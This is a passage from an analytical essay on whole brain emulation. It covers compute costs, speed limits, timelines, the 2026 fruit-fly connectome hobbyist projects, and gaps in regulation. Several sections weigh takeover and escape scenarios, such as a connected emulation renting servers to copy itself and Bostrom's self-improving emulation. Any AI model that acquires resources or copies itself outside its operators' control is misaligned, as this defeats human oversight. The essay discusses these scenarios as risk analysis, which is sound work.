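Timing is a bigger obstacle, since AI companies would have to wait while somebody finished the emulation. The memo therefore treats emulations as useful mainly during a worldwide pause in AI development. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10% chance that politics would then permit such a pause, for a combined chance of 1%. These are guesses, and raising each to 30% would make the combined chance 9%. Even then the plan would be unlikely to work, though perhaps worth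 some funding if the alternatives looked worse.

### What one emulation would cost

Most fears about emulation assume that copies are cheap to run. Zanichelli and colleagues found that estimates of the computing power needed for a human emulation range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a model must include.

The memo starts from a fairly detailed model in their report, which divides each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. There are about 170 trillion synapses, and each update of a synapse takes about eight operations:

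170 trillion × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The neurons add only about 2%. Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI companies use, can do about 67 trillion suitable operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take roughly 200,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

Most of those updates are unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a synapse usually has no new signal to process. A program could update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating how it had changed since the last one. Along with less precise arithmetic, this would cut the computing requirement to about 5,000 chips.

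The program would still have to store every synapse, including the idle ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the full set of synapses might fill several million gigabytes. The memo therefore estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits at this scale.

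The memo calculates that all the world's AI chips together could run 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026, based on a forecast that they would be equivalent to 40 million H100s by then. Nobody would stop every other AI system to run emulations, and one per cent of the chips could run only 20. These figures show how far present hardware is from running a population of billions.

Existing simulations are much cruder. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. According to Schons, they inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one researcher's brain and used an average of 600 synapses per neuron, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The program ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate.

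### How much the estimate depends on detail

Joseph Carlsmith gave a much lower figure in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second was probably enough to do anything a human brain can do. About 15 H100s could supply that, so 40 million of them could run about 2.7 million emulations at $30 an hour each.

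| Assumption | Chips per emulation | Emulations on 40 million chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | 40–100 | $800,000–$2 million |
| Update synapses only when signals arrive, cautious estimate | 40,000 | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| The same method, central estimate | 20,000 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Store only one byte per synapse | 2,125 | About 19,000 | $4,250 |
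| 10¹⁵ operations a second, ignoring memory | 15 | About 2.7 million | $30 |

Hanson's argument about wages would start to apply only in the last row of this table, where a copy could undercut a worker who earns $50 an hour. In every other row, running a copy costs far more than that.

But the bottom row leaves out memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 trillion bytes in total, or about one bit for every 18 synapses. A person's memories would not fit unless most of what synapses store turned out to be unnecessary or repetitive. Carlsmith was also estimating what it would take to match the brain's performance at tasks with any suitable program, rather than to reproduce a particular person. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he names memory as a further constraint and does not discuss how hard it would be to create the software.

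Engineers might avoid this by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation, a method called distillation. The network could probably learn what the person would do in the next few seconds. To capture how the person's beliefs and loyalties would change over ten years, engineers might have to run the full emulation for ten years of its own time and record the results. The emulated person would have to live through those years, and each year at normal speed would cost about $350 million at $40,000 an hour.

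Even a good imitation might not count as an emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, since it could produce the same answers by a different process. An employer who wanted a contract drafted might not care about the difference, but a ruler who wanted guards would care a great deal, because a network that had copied a guard's ordinary behaviour might act quite differently during a coup, which it had never seen in training. Compression is therefore more likely to produce cheap workers than cheap soldiers who stay loyal.

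The high estimates are also for present hardware, and nobody expects to have an emulation to run for decades. If the price of computing halved every two years, $40,000 an hour would fall to about $39 in 20 years. The price may not fall that steadily, and memory may get cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, but an emulation that arrived in the late 2040s could still be cheap enough to copy widely. High cost is a good reason not to expect an army of copies soon after an early breakthrough, but a much weaker reason if the breakthrough comes late, when the hardware overhang would be large.

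### A limit on speed

Speed may improve less than price. The detailed model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step must finish within 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the update.

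Spreading the model over more chips would shorten the calculation but cost more and require more communication between chips. At 100 times human speed, a step could last no more than a millionth of a second, which is about the time a signal's round trip between them takes. The memo therefore puts the practical limit at about five times human speed.

This makes the plan to speed up safety researchers less promising, and it also weakens the older warnings about emulations running 100 or 1,000 times as fast as a person. On this hardware, the first emulation could not get far ahead of everyone else by speed alone.

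The limit comes from a particular kind of computer, though, rather than from brains. Engineers at Heidelberg University have built chips whose circuits physically imitate neurons, and these run small networks about 1,000 times faster than living cells. Nobody has built such a system on the scale of a human brain, and its circuits would have to match the details of a real person's neurons. If general-purpose chips keep getting cheaper and nothing replaces them, emulations might become numerous without becoming very fast. Copies could still take people's jobs or staff a police force, but governments would have more time to respond than in Hanson's scenario.

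### Dangers that need only a few copies

At $40,000 an hour, a company would not replace its accountants with copies, but an intelligence service might still run a stolen copy of a weapons designer. A thousand hours of interrogation would cost $40 million, which a large state could easily pay for important secrets.

A dictator could also afford to keep a copy of himself running. Continuous operation would cost about $350 million a year, a small part of many national budgets. An institution that wanted to consult its dead founder for ten hours a year would pay $400,000. If the high cost estimates are right, a ruler could not afford a loyal copy for every resident, but he might be able to use AI for that work.

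The chips for one emulation would draw about 14 megawatts, since each H100 uses up to 700 watts. That is far too much for a private house but would be easy to hide inside a large data centre. Inspectors who looked for unusual electricity use might therefore miss a single emulation held prisoner, even if they could detect thousands being used as workers.

### When emulation might arrive

In a forecast published with his Asimov Press essay, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. He warns that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and its late-2040s date is about 15 years earlier than the 2064 median from Sandberg's model.

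The cost of mapping neurons shows why the range is so wide. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their report, shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion. According to the summary, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. By the report's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

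Even with a map, scientists would still have to model learning, which is the hardest part. Most present models keep connection strengths fixed or allow only very brief changes, so they cannot form lasting memories. To model learning, scientists need to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. An emulation without a model of these changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes but would be useless as an employee.

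Most surveys of experts are not about emulation. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people who worked on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. They asked when somebody would create a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median answers were a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The definition of a digital mind includes conscious chatbots and excludes unconscious emulations, so the results are little help in predicting when emulation will arrive. The sample was also small, and people who work on digital minds may be more inclined than others to expect them.

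*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey, on AI in general, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. They answered in late 2023, and AI has advanced very quickly since then.

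Nobody appears to have surveyed a large group of experts on whether whole brain emulation or another form of AGI will come first. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an explanatory page for newcomers to AI safety, researchers tend to think the first AGI will not be an emulation. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. These are judgments, but another form of AGI will probably come first, because companies already sell AI that writes software and nobody has a working model of a mouse's brain.

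### What changes if other AI comes first

Hanson's wage argument assumed that only a person, or a copy of one, could do a person's job. If AI can do it, employers have little reason to pay for emulations. In the memo's example, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. The 20,000 chips that run the emulation could instead run at least 1,250 copies of a large AI model.

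The gap might narrow if an emulation needed only 15 chips, about as many as the memo assumes for one copy of such a model. But AI developers can leave out everything in a brain that does not help with the job, such as breathing control, and redesign the rest. An emulation has to keep much of the original brain to remain the same person. Competition would therefore probably favour AI even if emulations became cheap.

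An early takeover by a self-improving emulation would also be less likely. Bostrom's scenario requires everyone else to have only human intelligence, but an emulation that appeared after AGI would have competitors at least as capable as itself. Selection among copies would matter less for the economy too, because AI would do most of the work.

AI could also lower wages, seize power or give a dictator obedient police, so its lead over emulation may only change the cause of these dangers. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would be no better off than if they had lost them to copied human minds.

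Emulations would still be valuable to someone who wanted a particular person. An AI cannot reveal a secret that only one engineer knows unless it can get the engineer to tell it. It might convincingly imitate a dictator after his death, but a dictator who wanted to survive would probably not accept an imitation. A sadist might want real victims. Theft of minds, immortal rulers and abuse of copies therefore depend much less on emulation arriving before other AI.

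### How AI could bring emulation forward

Advanced AI could remove some of the obstacles to emulation. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. According to Schons, new methods have made the whole job possible in about five years for $100 million. One of them is PATHFINDER, an AI program from Google that traces neurons and corrects errors. The others swell brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can resolve its synapses, and mark neurons with different proteins to tell them apart.

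Schons doubts that AI will speed up every stage as much. Technicians still have to prepare and photograph tissue, and chemical reactions take as long as they take. The memo accounts for these delays by asking how quickly an emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow:

- Growing neurons and measuring how they learn would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch needs one to three months to mature.
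- Scanning a mouse's brain and checking the model against the animal's behaviour would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing, photographing and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months, using thousands of microscopes at once.

The stages mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, about six months is just possible if everything works the first time, but more than a year is more realistic. It could take several years, especially if the developers also tested the method on monkeys or had to wait for equipment. By the memo's estimates, the fastest route would cost around $10 billion and the result would probably be worse than AI at most work, so it is unclear whether anyone would pay for it.

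If somebody did pay, emulation might arrive decades earlier than Schons expects, with little warning. The computers built for AI would already exist, and AI might also identify which biological details a model can omit, making each copy cheaper. A legislature that had put off protecting emulations because they seemed 40 years away might have only a year or two to decide who could scan a person and who could run or delete the resulting emulation.

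## Technology or deployment, and the fly brains released to the public (2024–2026)

A legislature with only a year or two to prepare would first have to decide what to regulate. It could try to stop anyone from emulating a human brain, or it could allow emulation and control how people used it. The deployment argument supports controlling use. It has four steps:

1. One emulation running at human speed, with no more access to money, laboratories and weapons than an ordinary person has, is about as powerful as one person.
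2. One person with ordinary access hardly ever causes a catastrophe. To cause one, an emulation would need something more, such as many copies, greater speed, an altered mind, a connection to critical systems or political control.
3. Somebody has to supply each of these. An operator buys the hardware, starts the copies or edits the file, and a government decides what an emulation may command.
4. The harm therefore comes from those decisions, and people could decide differently without giving up emulation.

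The first two steps seem right for harm that an emulation does to other people. They do not cover harm to the emulation itself, because an operator can torture a single copy at normal speed. Limits on the number and speed of copies would not protect that copy, though the operator would still be choosing to hurt it.

The third step of the argument is weaker. An emulation with an internet connection and a bank account could rent servers and start its own copies. After the operator's one decision to connect it, the emulation would make all the later decisions itself. The argument therefore gives early decisions about access far more weight than it seems to.

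### Would a criminal emulation get bored?

In the Carboncopies Foundation's 2024 essay, Wong goes further than the deployment argument, claiming with "almost a 100% certainty" that an emulation will not take over or destroy the world. Wong gives three main reasons.

Wong argues that duplicating a bad person would not make that person any smarter. A hundred clones of someone who cannot do calculus still cannot do calculus, and if one of them learned it, the others would not automatically understand it. This is true of each clone, but a hundred people can do many things that none of them could do alone. An operator could also wait until one copy had learned nuclear physics and then duplicate that copy. Wong adds that running millions of clones would be expensive, which is true at present prices.

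Wong also argues that motivation fades. It is hard to stay angry with someone for more than a few days, and an emulation that had centuries to plot against humanity would probably get bored and move on to something more enjoyable. That may well be true over a thousand years, but a plot need not take that long. An emulation running at five times human speed could do five years' work in one, and plenty of people stick with a project for five years. Its operator could also reset it before it lost interest. Most of the feared harms do not require anger. An employer who replaces workers with copies wants to save money, and a police officer enforcing a cruel law may just be doing a job.

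The third reason is that heavy computing is easy to notice. Anyone who ran an evil emulation at high speed would use an extraordinary amount of power and buy suspicious quantities of hardware. Wong makes an exception for the few very large data centres, but says that these are constantly monitored. Their owners watch for intruders and faults, but this monitoring doesn't reveal what every customer's program is for. If a government owned the data centre, the staff would be unlikely to report the emulation.

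Being noticed also doesn't guarantee being stopped. Other countries detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it still has nuclear weapons. Wong's point therefore applies best to a private criminal in a country with capable police, and much less well to a state.

Wong concludes that there is nothing to fear as long as people create emulations intelligently and stay vigilant afterwards. That is a large condition, and it brings the essay close to the deployment argument. Nobody can be almost 100% certain of safety that depends on vigilance.

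### Choices that are hard to refuse

An emulation is a file, and computers copy files whenever they make a backup or move a program to another machine. This weakens the deployment argument, in which copying is something an operator decides to add. Engineers could encrypt the file or tie it to a particular chip, but somebody would have to pay for and maintain this protection. Every organisation that held an emulation would have to keep choosing not to misuse it.

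Suppose each organisation with emulations has a 2% chance per year of breaking the agreed limits on copying. If only one organisation has them, the chance of a breach within ten years is about 18%. If 20 have them, the chance of at least one breach is about 98%, even though each breach would still be somebody's choice.

Competition could make the yearly chance much higher than 2%. A company that refused to copy its best engineer might lose its customers to a competitor that copied its own, and its shareholders could then replace the managers who had refused. A general might accept a ban on copied soldiers until an enemy appeared to be breaking it. The people in these cases still have a choice, but none of them could choose restraint without serious losses unless they all agreed to it.

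Human cloning gives only modest grounds for hope that countries could resist competitive pressure to deploy brain emulations. Many countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and no one is known to have produced a cloned child, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But a country gains almost nothing from a cloned baby, who takes as long to grow up as any other, while a copied engineer could start work the same day.

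Mistakes would also be hard to undo, since nobody can recall a file that other people have downloaded. A copy kept on a disconnected drive could become dangerous decades after a seemingly harmless leak, once computers were cheap enough to run it.

These replies show that controls on use would have to be in place before the first human emulation existed, and that a few well-guarded files would be much safer than many. They don't refute the conclusion that harm comes from use.

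### Do some inventions favour bad choices?

People have had the same argument about many other technologies. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner rejected the view that a technology is neutral and only its users matter. His most famous example was the bridges over Long Island's parkways. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the parkways did not allow buses anyway.

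Winner also made the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, or at least fit one much better than others. He thought the atom bomb required a strict chain of command, even in a democracy, because no society could safely let its soldiers decide for themselves when to use one. Advocates of solar power, by contrast, said it suited a decentralised society because households could run their own panels.

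Emulation does not clearly require either dictatorship or democracy, but under any political system, whoever controls an emulation's hardware has power over it. Design could reduce this dependence, for example by requiring the emulation's own secret key before its file would run. A company that left out such a lock would be making a political decision before any parliament had discussed it. This partly supports Winner's view against the deployment argument, because engineers make some choices much easier than others before users face them.

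In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Most people would never do it, but the few who did would be enough to destroy civilisation.

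According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no authority can reliably stop governments from doing the same, and people's motives vary so much that some people will cause harm. An invention could also be a black ball because it rewards whichever powerful state attacks first, or because it gives many people a small reason to do something that is disastrous when they all do it.

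At present costs, only states and large companies could run even one emulation, so the technology would not resemble Bostrom's example of a home-made nuclear weapon. It might come closer to his other two cases. Two governments that could steal each other's emulations might both want to strike first, and millions of employers might each have a reason to replace a few workers.

If Bostrom is right about how little the world can prevent, nobody could stop everyone who might choose to cause harm, so it hardly matters that each harm would depend on someone's choice. His remedies include slowing some research and greatly improving policing and global governance. He acknowledged that the surveillance needed to catch everyone intent on mass destruction could also help a tyrant. People who think governments can enforce limits on copying therefore have good reason to regulate use, while people who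 doubt it have a reason to regulate the research too. The best evidence so far about what people do with a downloadable brain comes from fruit flies.

### What the fly model computes

Most of the recent fly demonstrations descend from the model in which simulated sugar sets off the neurons that move the proboscis. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, describe each neuron's voltage v with one equation:

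dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. After 1.8 milliseconds, g in each neuron it contacts rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the connection is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. This change fades over a few milliseconds. By these equations, a resting neuron fires if signals reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

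The 0.275 was the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They took the other constants from earlier modelling and laboratory work.

With the real connectome, the signal from the sugar-sensing neurons reached the proboscis in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. The connectome therefore contains information about how a fly feeds.

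In their largest experiment, Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of these did cause it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of these caused movement. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, guessing "no movement" for every type would have been right 87% of the time.

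Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the light experiment, in which "no movement" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84%. The website Human Progress, in an account of Eon Systems' later work, gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result of the light experiment but not that of the full set of tests.

The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. It therefore handles inhibition badly, since there is usually no activity to inhibit. It also ignores the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and chemical signals that travel beyond a synapse. It does not simulate hunger or learning, so the simulated fly would respond to sugar the same way no matter how often it had tasted it.

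Research on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives another reason for caution. Scientists published a map of the connections between its only 302 neurons in 1986. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings showing that the map alone predicts poorly how activity spreads through the living worm, because its neurons also communicate outside their synapses. In 2014, programmers connected a simple model of the worm's wiring to a Lego robot, and its ability to stop before hitting a wall led to headlines about an uploaded worm. Neither that work nor the longer-running OpenWorm project has produced an emulation that behaves like a real worm in all respects.

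### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems revived the claim that an animal had been uploaded. It released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). He added that nobody knew what the fly experienced, but that Eon took the possibility of experience seriously.

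Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company had joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program did four things:

- It turned events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
- It calculated how that activity spread through the brain model.
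- It read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turned it into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom".
- It moved the body, which changed what the fly sensed next.

Eon's engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and used only a handful of the more than a thousand command neurons in a real fly. They added a second model to represent the visual system, but described its activity as "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. Most importantly, separate controllers coordinated the six legs, rather than the brain model. Engineers had already trained these controllers to walk by imitating real flies.

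Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls this a "puppet effect". A body that can already walk and groom will look like a fly whenever a signal triggers one of its routines, and Carboncopies argues that even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour. The video therefore could not show whether the brain model was any good. Lifelike movement does not require a copy of a fly's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically because researchers trained an artificial neural network on the movements of real flies.

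Carboncopies suggests better tests. A flying insect has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, so a proper emulation should show the same pattern of activity in that ring as the fly turns. It should also behave differently in different internal states, as a fly does when it is hungry rather than fed. If it is meant to be an upload of a particular fly, it should have that fly's memories. Eon's model has no memories from any fly, because it fixes every connection at a strength estimated from the number of synapses.

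Some of the sharpest criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex reports that Hanson, another adviser, reposted this criticism. Sandberg, also an adviser, was more positive and said both successes and failures would be informative.

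The critics were right about the word "uploaded". Eon was candid about the limits in its technical account, but far more people saw the video than read the account. If the same thing happened with a supposed human emulation, the public might grant rights to a mere imitation of a person, or come to distrust a real emulation because earlier claims had been false. To regulate emulations, lawmakers would need a test that did not depend on how lifelike the video looked.

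### A brain that anyone could download

Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, because the connectome it was built from covered only the brain. On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a map that includes a nerve cord. Google Research produced the map with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners, and it covers the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with 166,691 neurons.

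Within three days somebody had connected the fly brain to the video game *Doom*, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). Other hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing *Super Mario 64*, solving a Rubik's Cube and parking a car. Parking the car took hundreds of failed attempts. By late September there were hundreds of such projects.

In one example, software engineer Alex Wormuth connected a model of a fly's brain to the game *Doom*. He converted each frame into 3,335 signals for brightness and 811 for colour, fed them to the model's light-sensing neurons, and translated activity elsewhere in the network into moving, turning and shooting. When the player's character took damage, the program stimulated two neurons that signal punishment, which changed the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Wormuth warned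 that there was no evidence the fly was learning to survive longer, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. An earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning.

He also gave a virtual fly $100 to trade bitcoin. The program showed the fly a price chart, then stimulated 15 reward neurons when it made money and two punishment neurons when it lost. After a day the fly was about a dollar ahead, which might have been chance.

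Some people treated the virtual flies as victims. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, mentions a Reddit user who suggested that the hobbyists were torturing a fly. Qubit reports that another programmer felt so sorry for the flies that he built them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

### Why most of the flies were not emulations

Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked for the demonstrations' source code. Most of the demonstrations whose code he found did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own circuits. The fly in the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained on a single song and could not play others, because it made little use of what it saw and had more or less memorised one sequence of moves.

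Other programmers added a flexible, trainable program that chose actions based on the connectome's activity. Such a program can often learn a task from almost any complicated network, so the flies might have played just as well with different wiring. Still others adjusted the connections until the network did what they wanted, but by then it was no longer the fly's brain in any useful sense. Mineault concluded that "the connectome is beside the point" in such projects.

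A simple check would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and train the system again. If the shuffled version played just as well, the original wiring would have contributed nothing. Without such a check, Leong's claim in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) that the games were validating the map's real-world usefulness has little support.

Mineault thinks that getting an intact connectome to sense and act properly is still a research problem because a wiring map leaves out so much, though the new nerve cord data could help greatly. In *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard, the Princeton researcher Arie Matsliah similarly said that the hobbyists filled the gaps with assumptions or non-biological parts.

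### What open release changed

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had already described the September map in a preprint the previous October, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, but hobbyists had paid it little attention. The craze began only after Google's announcement, when AI tools could write most of the code. The programmer behind the *Super Mario 64* project said that AI had written all of her code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. People who release a brain map therefore cannot judge its effects by how few people can use it today, because better tools may suddenly make it easy for everyone to use.

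The fly's nervous system was slow and expensive to measure, but the resulting map is quick and cheap to copy. Checking the map took 44 person-years of work. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a game add-on that contains a simplified version of the entire wiring diagram, without its weakest connections, in about 23 megabytes. An ordinary home internet connection of 100 megabits per second can download that in two seconds, and a good desktop computer can run one fly in real time. The Polish site Geekweek reported well over ten thousand downloads a day from FlyWire Codex, a site for exploring fly connectomes.

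Nobody could now recall all of these files, and the licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the map as long as they give credit. These terms are entirely appropriate for a fruit fly, and they have helped scientists as well as gamers. But the case confirms the objection that a project can lose control of a digital brain almost immediately after release.

The episode also tests Wong's assurance that early emulations would be open-source and very closely watched by leading experts. The fly map was open, so nobody needed permission to use it, and experts examined the projects only after they had spread. Nelson Spruston, who runs Janelia, told the New York Times that he had certainly not imagined this kind of application, although he found it exciting. His surprise suggests that anyone planning to release a human scan cannot count on others to use it as intended.

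However, the episode also supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view that open research makes mistakes easier to find. Because the code for many of the demonstrations was public, Mineault could show that they were misleading. In March, by contrast, Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, as The Decoder noted. Outsiders therefore could not easily check the connection, which mattered most.

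None of this is much evidence of how human emulations would behave. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little from fly to fly and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. A model with no personal memories may be a reasonable first approximation of a fly, but it would be useless as a copy of a person. A human emulation's file might also be about 100 million times as large as the one in the game add-on, so it could not spread nearly as easily.

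The flies also had no opinions about being copied, no loyalty to one another and no plans, so they provide no evidence about whether human copies would cooperate, rebel or accept deletion. They don't show that people would abuse a human emulation for fun either, because most of the hobbyists presumably thought their flies felt nothing, and were probably right given how crude the models were.

There was still no shared standard for how to treat such models. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thought the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient and did not want the experiments to stop, but still had a nagging feeling that something was wrong. Six months earlier, Andregg had taken seriously the possibility that a similar model had experiences. If a better model of a mouse were released on the same terms, thousands of people could be running it before anyone had agreed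 on how to treat it.

### Rules for research, copies and consent

Someone who accepts the deployment argument would want different laws from someone who thinks that nobody can keep emulation under control once it exists.

| What the rules would cover | If people can control its use | If they probably cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Allow it, with checks on the final steps towards a human emulation | Restrict scanning and modelling long before a human emulation is possible |
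| Scans | License the people who hold them | Ban scans detailed enough to run |
| Copies | Register them and limit their number | Ban even one |
| Computing power | Require data centres to report large emulation projects | Also block any project big enough to run one |
| Access | Keep emulations away from weapons, power grids and command of the police | The same, in case the ban fails |
| Consent | Let the volunteer and every copy refuse particular uses | Do not treat a volunteer's consent as enough to permit a scan |

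No country appears to have passed a law specifically about whole brain emulation, though existing rules apply to parts of it. European law on animal experiments protects living vertebrates and a few invertebrates such as octopuses. It does not cover simulated animals, so a researcher could do almost anything to an emulated mouse without breaking the law on animal experiments.

Privacy law offers some protection for brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and its Supreme Court later ordered an American company to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Both state laws define it as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system. A scan of preserved tissue records structure, not activity, so it might fall outside the definition. The European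 Union's main data protection law does not apply to the dead, so it would probably not cover anyone whose brain had been sliced for scanning.

Laws against human cloning would not limit copies either, because lawmakers wrote them with embryos in mind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. This threshold would suit emulations poorly, since the volunteer's brain did the learning before anyone scanned it. A rule about emulations would have to count the computing power used to run them.

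Consent is the largest gap. Webb noticed that anyone who wanted the fly to play *Super Mario 64* had to supply their own copy of the game, because Nintendo owns it, while the fly has no rights over its own connectome. People can donate their brains to science, but permission to study dead tissue does not settle whether researchers may run an emulation of it. A copy that later wanted to refuse might have no standing in court. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise artificial intelligence as a legal person, and a judge might well decide that this includes emulations.

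Rules on access are at a similarly early stage. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding and did not address whether a brain emulation would count as a human.
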